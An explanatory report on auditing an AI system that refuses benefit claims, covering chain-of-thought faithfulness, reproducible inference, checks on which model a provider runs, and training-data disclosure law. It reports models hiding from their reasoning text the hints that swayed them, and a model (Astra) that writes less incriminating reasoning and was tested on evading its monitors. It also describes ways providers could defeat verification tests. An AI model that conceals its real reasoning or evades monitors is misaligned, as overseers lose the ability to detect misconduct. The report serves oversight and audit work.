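Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Text hints affected 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought depended on the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

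Young also applied a second method, which searched for keywords and sent texts without a match to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Faithful, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| the question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
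| the automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint ranks first by one method and second to last by the other. A likely reason is that a keyword search counts "The professor says C, but let me check" as an acknowledgement, even if the text then presents independent grounds for C. In Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), keywords alone gave an overall rate of 74.4%, compared with 82.6% for keywords and panel. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 68.3% with Claude as judge and 98.9% with keywords and panel. A real measurement that means little could therefore let a vendor advertise its model's reasoning as "99% faithful".

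The new results do not show that models became more faithful after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, but Young used more explicit hints and a different standard for judging, and the model may have changed in the meantime. He had no human-labelled cases to check the judges against. In both studies, the reasoning text often omitted something that had changed the answer.

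### When the model needs the text

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues against dismissing chains of thought because of such tests. Faithfulness in every situation is a very high bar, and most safety analyses may not require it. METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for tasks that require memory or planning.

This objection applies strongly to hint tests. Copying a suggested letter takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. This is true even for hard questions, such as the 198 graduate-level science questions among Young's 498. To add up a long bank statement, by contrast, a model may have to write subtotals and use them in later steps, because it does a limited amount of computation for each token. In another post from 2025, METR reports a finding by Google DeepMind that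 chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them to complete its task.

An auditor can test this need by editing the text. Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023, cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. In the benefits case, the auditor could change the written total from €9,400 to €19,400 and let the model continue. If the model then stopped counting the applicant's income as low, the written total affected the result.

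The same text could record the arithmetic well but the refusal poorly. The model may not need written steps to judge whether a letter sounds credible, and a name or a spelling mistake could affect that judgement without the text showing it.

### What makes the text less useful

Training can make reasoning look better without making it more faithful. Suppose a developer rewards chains of thought that look fair and penalises any that mention an applicant's name. The model can earn a higher reward by leaving the name out of the text while still using it in the decision. An auditor who reads the text would then wrongly conclude that the model's decisions had become fairer.

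Models can also do more of their computation without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between written tokens. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for monitoring chains of thought.

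The office may not receive the full reasoning text, because some providers show users only a summary. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning text but not in the visible answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who saw only the answers would have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases. A good summary might reveal more, but the office can't check what a summary leaves out without reading the original.

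When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well overseers can detect misconduct from its reasoning text, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety documentation as calling the decrease "substantial". The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to break safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the company concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

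### Stated reasons as evidence of accountability

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's stated reasons are useful to auditors even if the model composed them after making the decision. The paper draws on a theory of accountability in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament, and the forum judges the explanation. Members of a parliament, for example, judge a minister's explanation without being able to inspect the minister's thoughts. The paper treats the AI system as a stand-in for the actor but does not claim that it is morally responsible. In the paper's view, the system's reasons show which values it tends to appeal to, and auditors can trace these values back to its training data.

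To test this, the researchers fine-tuned three models on rules of everyday conduct drawn from online communities, or on versions of those rules rewritten to break the norms. The models then faced dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that someone had been appointed through favouritism. Two of the researchers classified the models' reasons without knowing which version of a model had written them.

Under neutral instructions, the original Llama model cited safety rules or professional boundaries in 40% of responses and moral principles in another 40%. The version trained on norm-breaking rules gave self-interested reasons in 85% of responses, often to protect someone's reputation. The sample had 180 responses across nine combinations of model version and instructions, so 85% is about 17 of 20 responses. In Qwen, another of the models, the shift was weaker and moral reasons still predominated.

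The experiment supports using stated reasons to investigate a model's training. If hundreds of the office's refusals cited "incomplete documents", an auditor could look for that phrase in the fine-tuning data. But changing the instructions alone also changed the reasons. Even the norm-breaking Llama always appealed to moral principles when told to value honesty and fairness, and the original model gave self-interested reasons in 85% of cases when told the opposite. The office writes the instructions, so it can influence the reasons that auditors will read. This does not prove that the new reasons were false, because instructions can change decisions as well as reasons.

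A model's stated reasons are useful to a refused applicant when they are visibly wrong. If the model writes that she has €30,000 in savings but her bank statement shows €300, an official can reverse the refusal without knowing what caused it. The official can also do this if the model gives a ground that is not in the policy.

Written reasons help the applicant much less if she does have savings, the policy counts them, and her spelling tipped the result. The stated reason is then accurate about her and permitted by the policy, so she has nothing to dispute. An auditor would have to compare her case with others to find the problem. If 40 of 100 applicants with the same income, dependants and savings received aid, savings cannot fully explain her refusal. Nguyen and colleagues recognise the related danger that people find a harmful decision harder to contest when its justification is explicit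 and consistent. In their main test, 63.4% of the norm-breaking Llama's responses were wrong by the reference norms, yet the stated rule and the chosen action agreed.

The accountability argument therefore justifies holding the office to the reasons it gives, but not treating those reasons as the cause of the decision.

### What the law requires for an affected person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that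 referred the case, the information the company supplied suggested that she was creditworthy.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

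The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Under the points rule, the office could do this in one sentence: "Without your savings, you would have scored 5 points and received aid."

For the language model, the office would have to compare refusal rates for her letter with and without the savings. If the rate fell sharply, the office could truthfully tell her that savings had a large effect. The chain of thought might suggest which facts to vary, but it can't establish by itself which principles the model "actually applied". The comparison also can't measure the effect of features that nobody thought to change, and a letter contains far more that could affect the decision than the defined set of data used for a credit score.

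This GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but it may still apply when an official signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. An applicant could make a similar argument about an official who approves almost everything the model drafts.

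Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most kinds of high-risk system. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the people affected believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can create exceptions.

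The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties but left Article 86's start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. However, the rules that classify a benefits system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether the applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

Article 86 does not specify whether the "main elements" must be those that caused the model's output, so stated reasons might satisfy it more easily than they would satisfy the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which makes it most useful when an official takes a real part in the decision. That official can explain how they used the model's draft and give their own reasons for refusing aid. If the official merely approved the draft, the applicant has a good argument that the GDPR applies, and the office would need more than the model's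 text to show how the model processed her data.

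## Running the same model again and proving which model ran

The office could show how much the applicant's savings mattered by running the model again on her letter with the savings removed. This comparison means little unless the office uses the same model both times and knows how much two runs can differ on an unchanged letter. Some of that difference comes from randomness the operator chose. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change an answer even when the operator has switched the randomness off.

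### Temperature and seeds

A language model gives every token a raw score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)).

Suppose "refuse" has a probability of 0.6 and "grant" 0.4 at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2 they are 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

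The software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled answer is therefore repeatable in principle, if the weights, the input, the method of picking tokens, the generator's state and the numerical details all stay the same. SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, lets users send a seed with each request, according to its documentation, *Deterministic Inference*. In its deterministic mode, the program uses a seed of 42 if they don't send one.

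Officials can also cheat with stored seeds. An official who wanted a refusal could try one seed after another until the model refused, and store only that seed. If the probability of refusal is 0.6, this would take fewer than two attempts on average, and every later re-run would reproduce the refusal. The office can prevent this by publishing a rule that derives the seed from the case number.

A seed has no effect on information the system looks up. If the software checks the applicant's income in a tax database, a re-run in June may receive a different figure than the original run did in March. Hydari and Iqbal recommend replaying recorded replies instead of querying live sources. This works only as long as the re-run follows the original. If it differs by one token and then requests a different tax record, the office has no stored reply to give it.

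### Rounding, and how it changes a text

Temperature 0 should remove all variation, but in practice it doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078125 apart. An example from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) adds the same three numbers in two orders:

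- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 gives 1.0078125. The small numbers add up to 0.0043, and 1.0043 is closer to 1.0078125 than to 1.
- (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 gives 1.0. The computer rounds 1.0016 down to 1, then rounds 1.0027 down to 1 as well.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result in this example. Yuan and colleagues also show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the last digits even in FP32, so finer steps reduce these differences but don't eliminate them.

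A tiny difference matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of the paper's examples, the model had written the same text so far in two runs. In one run, "know" then had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have". That choice fed into every later token, so the two answers differed from then on.

Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If the top two tokens have a 1 in 10,000 chance of swapping at each step, a 500-token answer will be unchanged about 95% of the time, but a 10,000-token answer only about 37% of the time.

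Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used greedy decoding throughout and changed only the computing set-up. They tested 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows how much each model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics test, varied across these configurations.

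| Model | Standard deviation in bfloat16 | in FP16, another 16-bit format | in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so 9.15 percentage points is a little under three questions. On MATH500, a larger test, the first model's standard deviation was 1.04% in bfloat16 and 0.12% in FP32. Reasoning models varied more because they write longer answers and often have near-ties. The two reasoning models' answers to the same AIME question typically differed in length by about 9,000 tokens between configurations.

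FP32 weights take twice as much memory as 16-bit weights, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 for each computation. This makes most results repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular result will be.

Rounding also affects sampled answers. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and refuses an application if that number is below the model's probability of refusal. If the seed produces 0.598, the software refuses at a probability of 0.600 but grants the application if rounding shifts the probability to 0.596. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tested four models on several kinds of GPU and found that token probabilities shifted noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore most likely to change the decision for applicants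 whose probability of refusal is not close to 0 or 1.

### Why a busy server can give a different answer

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the many operations that a GPU carries out in parallel, which can finish in a different order each time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted that explanation and argued that it was incomplete. The company's researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time. In the programs that compute a language model's output, the order of additions hardly ever depends on which operations finish first.

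Thinking Machines Lab instead attributes most of the variation to changes in batch size. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the GPU can take one request and add its numbers from first to last. When the batch is small, the software keeps all the cores busy by dividing one request's sum among several of them and then combining the partial sums. Four numbers might be added as ((a + b) + c) + d at a busy time and as (a + b) + (c + d) at a quiet one, with different rounding. An identical batch would give an identical result, but nobody can arrange for the other users to send the same requests again. The applicant's refusal may have depended on how many other people were using the server.

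The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The remedy is batch invariance, which means adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software may split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 or eight of 125, depending on how many cores are free. Batch-invariant software always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

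Batch invariance slows a model down because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller Qwen model on one GPU, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The researchers had not put much effort into speed, and matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of its speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's developers built on this work and kept their version compatible with several common ways of speeding up a server.

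Making runs repeatable also slows reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a great many answers during training. verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, the documentation of a software library for such training, puts the typical loss of throughput at 10–30%, or significantly more if a separate model that scores the answers must also be repeatable. It advises users to leave full determinism off in production.

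An operator can limit this extra work to the requests that need repeatable output. *LLM-42* (2026) does this by adapting speculative decoding, a technique in which the software generates tokens quickly and then checks them. The office could require repeatability for decisions on aid but not for questions about opening hours.

Even with batch-invariant software, a model reliably repeats an answer only when the hardware and software stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that the output can still change when an operator spreads the model over a different number of GPUs, and proposes a method to prevent this. An outside auditor who wants exact repetition today should expect to copy the provider's whole set-up.

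### Exact repetition and agreement in distribution

How much of this effort an audit needs depends on what it is meant to check. Suppose the office processes the same 10,000 letters on each of two differently configured machines. Fifty refusals on the first machine become grants on the second, and 45 grants become refusals. The refusal rate differs by only 0.05 percentage points, but 95 people get a different decision. The results agree closely in distribution, meaning that each outcome occurs about as often on both machines, even though some individual decisions differ.

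To measure how often a system goes wrong, an auditor only needs reruns to have the same distribution of outputs. Repeating a run exactly would just reproduce the same sample. Yuan and colleagues recommend running each test several times with random sampling and reporting the average with its margin of error. On a test as small as AIME'24, a single run can make one model look better than another because of the number of GPUs used.

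An auditor needs exact repetition to check whether this model, given this letter and these instructions, produced the recorded refusal. If the software is batch-invariant and the set-up matches, a re-run that ends in a grant means that something in the record is wrong. Ordinary software can produce the same mismatch even when the record is correct, so the auditor can conclude very little from it.

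To find out how close the applicant came to receiving aid, the auditor has to run her letter with many different seeds, because an exact repetition only reproduces the original refusal. If 45 of 100 runs end in a grant, a grant was almost as likely as the recorded refusal, and an official has good reason to decide the case afresh.

### When the model behind a name changes or disappears

A re-run also requires the old model, and a model's name may not identify it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, warned in *Safety cases we can check together* (August 2026) that the "Model 4.5" people use today might be a different model tomorrow. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a large marketplace for AI models that lists the same weights under several names. Some names are dated and refer to a fixed version, while others end in "latest" and switch to a newer version when one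 appears. The office should therefore use a dated name.

The software that runs a model can also change its behaviour, even when the weights stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that systematically kept the most probable tokens from being chosen. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, or code with obvious syntax errors, and the bug went undetected for weeks. Several companies run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Moonshot compared these services' tool use with that of a reference version, some reached only 61–72% similarity.

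Once a developer retires a version of a secret model, outsiders cannot re-run it at all, even if they kept the letter, the instructions and the seed. METR's investigators had a similar problem with OpenAI's deactivated model in 2026. Anyone who has saved a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it, although repeating a result exactly also requires the old software and suitable hardware. Before signing the contract, an office that rents a secret model could ask the developer to keep each version available for as long as applicants can appeal.

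### Tests that need only text

Even when a model is still available, customers may doubt that they are getting it. A company that rents out someone else's model can save money by running a smaller model under the same name or by quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Weights stored in 4 bits take a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, but each can have only 16 different values, so the answers may get worse.

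In a distribution test, the tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The service fails if the difference is larger than chance would produce between two sets from the trusted copy. Bruckner reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way, and that 11 failed. These failures don't show that the companies cheated, since a bug or an undisclosed setting could also shift the answers, but in each case customers were getting something other than the reference model.

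The tester doesn't need the suspect service's weights, but needs a reference to compare its answers with. Anyone with enough computing power can run a reference for an open-weight model, but for a secret model the tester has to trust the developer's own service. Zhu and colleagues devised a version of the test that requires the tester to hold the weights, because it compares each answer with typically 100 answers from a local copy and uses that copy's token probabilities.

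A provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the genuine model and give ordinary customers a cheaper one. A distribution test also provides little evidence about any single answer. The genuine model can produce many different texts, so a provider could occasionally substitute its own text without changing the overall distribution much.

Bruckner's fingerprints make such tests cheap. They rely on language models' known difficulty with choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a model strongly favours certain numbers, and different models favour different ones. Bruckner put ten such tasks, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, to 165 models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. About 326,000 requests cost $34.44 in total.

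To check a claimed identity, the tester compares the answers with a fingerprint taken earlier from a service the tester trusts. Nobody outside that service needs the weights. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors at the threshold where the two rates are equal. With eight combinations and about 120 requests, this equal error rate was 10.6%.

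These error rates are too high to justify an accusation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services substitute another model. The full test would catch about 93 of them, but it would also flag about 66 of the 900 that don't, so roughly 4 in 10 of the flagged services would be flagged wrongly. Bruckner's substitutes were also entirely different models, so his error rates don't show how often the test would catch a quantised copy of the right one. The benefits office could still use the test as an alarm by taking a fingerprint when it approves the system, repeating the questions every week and investigating if the answers shift.

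Bruckner found that one service's own-brand flagship model gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Among 34 pairs of providers that claimed to offer the same model, 10 differed as much on the test as different models would be expected to.

Bruckner argues that a provider cannot easily evade the test, because the questions look like ordinary traffic and the tester can rephrase them freely. To imitate a model's answers to any such question, the provider would in effect have to run that model. But it could send every short request to the genuine model and every long one, including the applicant's letter, to a cheaper substitute. It would keep most of its savings, because short requests cost little to answer. The method also requires a direct one-word answer, so he had to exclude models that always reason at length before answering.

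### Checking tokens against the weights

An auditor who has the weights can use a much stronger test. Token-DiFR, developed by Karvonen and colleagues, compares each token in an answer with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen using the same seed. It relies on the sampling method most software uses, which adds a random amount, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines these random amounts, so the auditor can compute them too.

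For example, "refuse" has a score of 0.405 and "grant" a score of 0, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The seed produces random amounts of 0.2 for "refuse" and 1.1 for "grant". The totals are 0.605 and 1.1, so the model should answer "grant". If the provider returned "refuse", its token falls short by

1.1 − 0.605 = 0.495.

A rounding error could explain a shortfall of 0.001, but probably not one of 0.495. The auditor caps very large shortfalls, averages the shortfalls over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted machines. An honest provider's average is small because the shortfall is 0 when the tokens match, and more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the researchers' tests.

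Token-DiFR distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999, using 300 tokens of output. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of cheating output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smaller deviations take more text to detect. On one Qwen model, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect when the auditor accepted output from two types of GPU as honest, because the differences between the two GPUs' output were almost as large as those caused by the temperature change.

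The provider's only extra work is to use a seed that the auditor knows. At temperature 0 there is no random sampling, so auditors can already check services that offer open-weight models, even without the provider's cooperation. Checking is also faster than generating, because the auditor's copy can process the finished text all at once. If the auditor chooses which answers to check only after the provider has produced them, the provider can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

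This leaves a cheating provider little freedom within any answer that the auditor checks. It can still choose between tokens that are almost tied, and it can cheat so seldom that the auditor's sample is unlikely to include a false answer. The benefits office faces a bigger obstacle, because the auditor needs the model's weights. If the weights are secret, only the developer or someone it trusts with a copy can run the test.

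Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that detects 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens. The provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations with its answer, and the auditor recomputes them. A dishonest provider can defeat this version by having a cheaper program write a refusal, running the genuine model over the finished text, and sending the resulting activations. These would match the auditor's, even though the genuine model did not write the refusal.

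### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that ties the developer to one set of weights. For each answer, the developer then produces a mathematical proof that those weights give that output for that input. Customers can check the proof quickly and learn nothing else about the weights.

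Producing the proof is slow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one recent system took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Another, for a model with 13 billion, took 803 seconds per token to prove the computation and 986 seconds to generate the accompanying commitments. For a 2,000-token answer, the second system would need about 18 days for the proof and 23 days for the commitments. These systems also require whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs.

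Researchers discussed this problem at a May 2026 workshop organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the gap has been closing over the past two years and that real-time proofs for the most capable models are becoming plausible "in coming years". Until then, a developer might be able to prove which model made a single disputed decision if the answer is only a word or two, but could not do this for everything its model writes.

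*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation that proofs require by proving only a sample of requests. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later demands proofs for them. The developer proves how far the scores behind its answer were from those of the committed model at full precision, and doesn't have to prove that every digit matched. Over many requests, a substitute model or cruder arithmetic produces larger distances than rounding does. The developer keeps its weights secret, and the prototype reduced the server's throughput by less than 1%.

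The saving depends on Guo and colleagues' assumption that a provider cheats to save money and so has to cheat often, on at least 10% of requests. At that rate, auditing 3,000 requests has about a 95% chance of catching the provider, even if the test recognises only 1% of the false answers. If the provider cheats on only 1 request in 1,000, the chance falls to about 3%. A company that wanted to change the decisions about a few particular applicants would probably escape detection.

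Even with a valid proof for every request, the developer could generate several answers and prove only the one it preferred, unless a rule fixed the seed in advance. The office could also send the model an incomplete letter, and the proof would show only that the computation on that letter was correct.

Trusted execution environments can already prove which weights they loaded, with much less overhead. Guo and colleagues put it at about 20% on an Nvidia H100. However, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to the workshop report, current versions also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally can't run the largest models at scale. The report still describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs outputs so that others can trace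 them to a specific set of weights.

### Audrey Tang's proposal

Knowing that the answer came from the committed weights is of limited use if nobody knows whether evaluators tested those same weights. Tang observes that when developers publish safety test results today, outsiders cannot confirm that the tests used the system that customers receive, or that the published transcript is complete. Makers of operating systems already do better, in Tang's view, because they can give every component a hash. Tang proposes three steps for AI models:

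1. The developer publishes a hash of each version it deploys as part of the model's name, and runs the model in a way that allows exact repetition.
2. A trusted execution environment records the safety tests, with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it, for example once public models already surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks. Outsiders can then check the hash and the transcripts for themselves.

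Together, the steps would expose most silent changes. If a developer altered the weights and published the new hash, the recorded tests would clearly belong to a different version. Quantised copies would need their own hashes. But a developer could publish one hash and run a different model, and until the release date only those who hold the weights could detect this by re-running it. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs until then, which would reintroduce their computational overhead.

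The proposal would also solve the problem of retirement, but only once the old version is released. Anyone could then run it, and an office that had kept its letters, seeds and outputs could let outsiders repeat its decisions. The office would also have to keep its own instructions and filters, because the developer's hash does not cover them.

Someone would also have to decide when public models had overtaken the one in escrow, and the developer would have a commercial reason to deny it. If the release came four years after the refusal, the applicant's deadline to appeal would probably have passed. It would help her more if the escrow holder were allowed to re-run disputed cases confidentially before the release.

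## Access to training data and rebuilding a model from it

A matching hash can link an answer to particular weights, but it doesn't show how training produced those weights. That depends on the training data, which only the developer holds for most large language models. An auditor who wants to know why the benefits office's model misreads certain letters, or whether its developer described the training truthfully, needs that data or a substitute.

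### What auditors use training data for

Suppose the model often overlooks dependants in letters by people writing in a second language. Tests on the finished model can show this, and an auditor with the training data can look for the cause. Perhaps the developer fine-tuned the model on 20,000 labelled letters, and the people who labelled them entered "no dependants" whenever a letter used an unusual word for "child". Correcting the labels and repeating the fine-tuning would deal with the cause, while adding a sentence to the model's instructions would at best counteract its effects.

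Auditors also need the training data to check whether it contains test questions, a problem called contamination. If the data contains 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, and the model answers all of those and 70% of the rest correctly, the model scores (200 + 560)/1,000 = 76%, although its accuracy on new questions is 70%. An auditor with the data can search it for long runs of words from the test, then score the 800 questions with no match separately. This search misses rephrased and translated questions, so more questions may be contaminated than it finds.

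Unlawful and biased material is often visible only in the data itself. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece in favour of disclosure laws, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in the dataset behind an early text-to-image model only because outside researchers could inspect the data.

Rebuilding a model requires the most access to its training data, because it takes every document in the order the model processed them. Tracing a fault may take only a few thousand documents. If the developer fine-tuned the model on the office's own past decisions, the office already holds the part of the data most likely to explain a refusal, and could show it to an auditor without revealing the developer's secrets.

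### Why developers withhold it

Developers cite competition, copyright, personal data and security as their main reasons for keeping training data secret. Each is a better argument against publishing the data than against letting an auditor see it.

Elon Musk's company xAI objected on competitive grounds when it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.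 OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the required summaries. This is weak evidence about the effects of disclosing full datasets, which would reveal far more to competitors. But even a real trade secret can be disclosed to someone bound to keep it confidential, which is how the CJEU resolved the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

The copyright argument combines two concerns. First, the developer may have no right to pass the data on. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that developers scraped some collections under legal exceptions for text and data mining, which do not cover redistribution. Second, disclosure could show rightsholders whom to sue, but a developer's wish to avoid lawsuits is a poor reason for secrecy.

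Supervised inspection during a lawsuit addresses the concern that giving outsiders access to training data would let them redistribute it. A court can let the claimant's experts search the data on a computer the developer controls, forbid them to copy it, and restrict who may read their report. But someone has to sue first, and the findings may stay confidential. The refused applicant would need a legal claim against a developer she has never dealt with.

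The strongest reason not to publish training data is that it contains personal information. Scraped text includes names, addresses and accounts of illness, and the letters in a benefits dataset would be even more sensitive. An auditor could often work with counts instead, such as the number of letters labelled "no dependants" that contain the word "daughter". This count would be useful and would not reveal anyone's letter. A narrow enough question could still identify a family, so someone would have to screen the questions. Privacy is not a reason to withhold the name of a public dataset.

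In data poisoning, an attacker plants text for a developer to collect. Hatta describes this as a well-documented attack to which scraped web data is especially vulnerable. Attackers could use a list of the sites a developer scrapes to decide where to plant text, but other people could also use it to find what was planted. The developer could limit the risk by publishing the list after it has finished collecting data.

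The protected processors from Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot might suit contamination checks. A processor would compare the evaluator's questions with the developer's training data and release only the number of matches. The pilot tested a finished model and did not try this.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which others can adapt to many tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement applies to open-source models too, and covers every stage of training through the final fine-tuning. In California, AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required a "high-level summary" of training data since 1 January 2026 for generative AI systems released from the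 start of 2022 onward.

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | main public datasets; the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) | sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount | one of three very broad ranges for each type of data, such as text | number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Licensed data | limited information | whether the developer bought or licensed datasets |
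| People's data | minimal information about data from users of the provider's products | whether datasets include personal information |
| AI-generated data | names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market | whether the developer used any |
| List of individual works | not required | not required |
| Penalty | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | none of its own; the attorney general can use the law on unfair competition |

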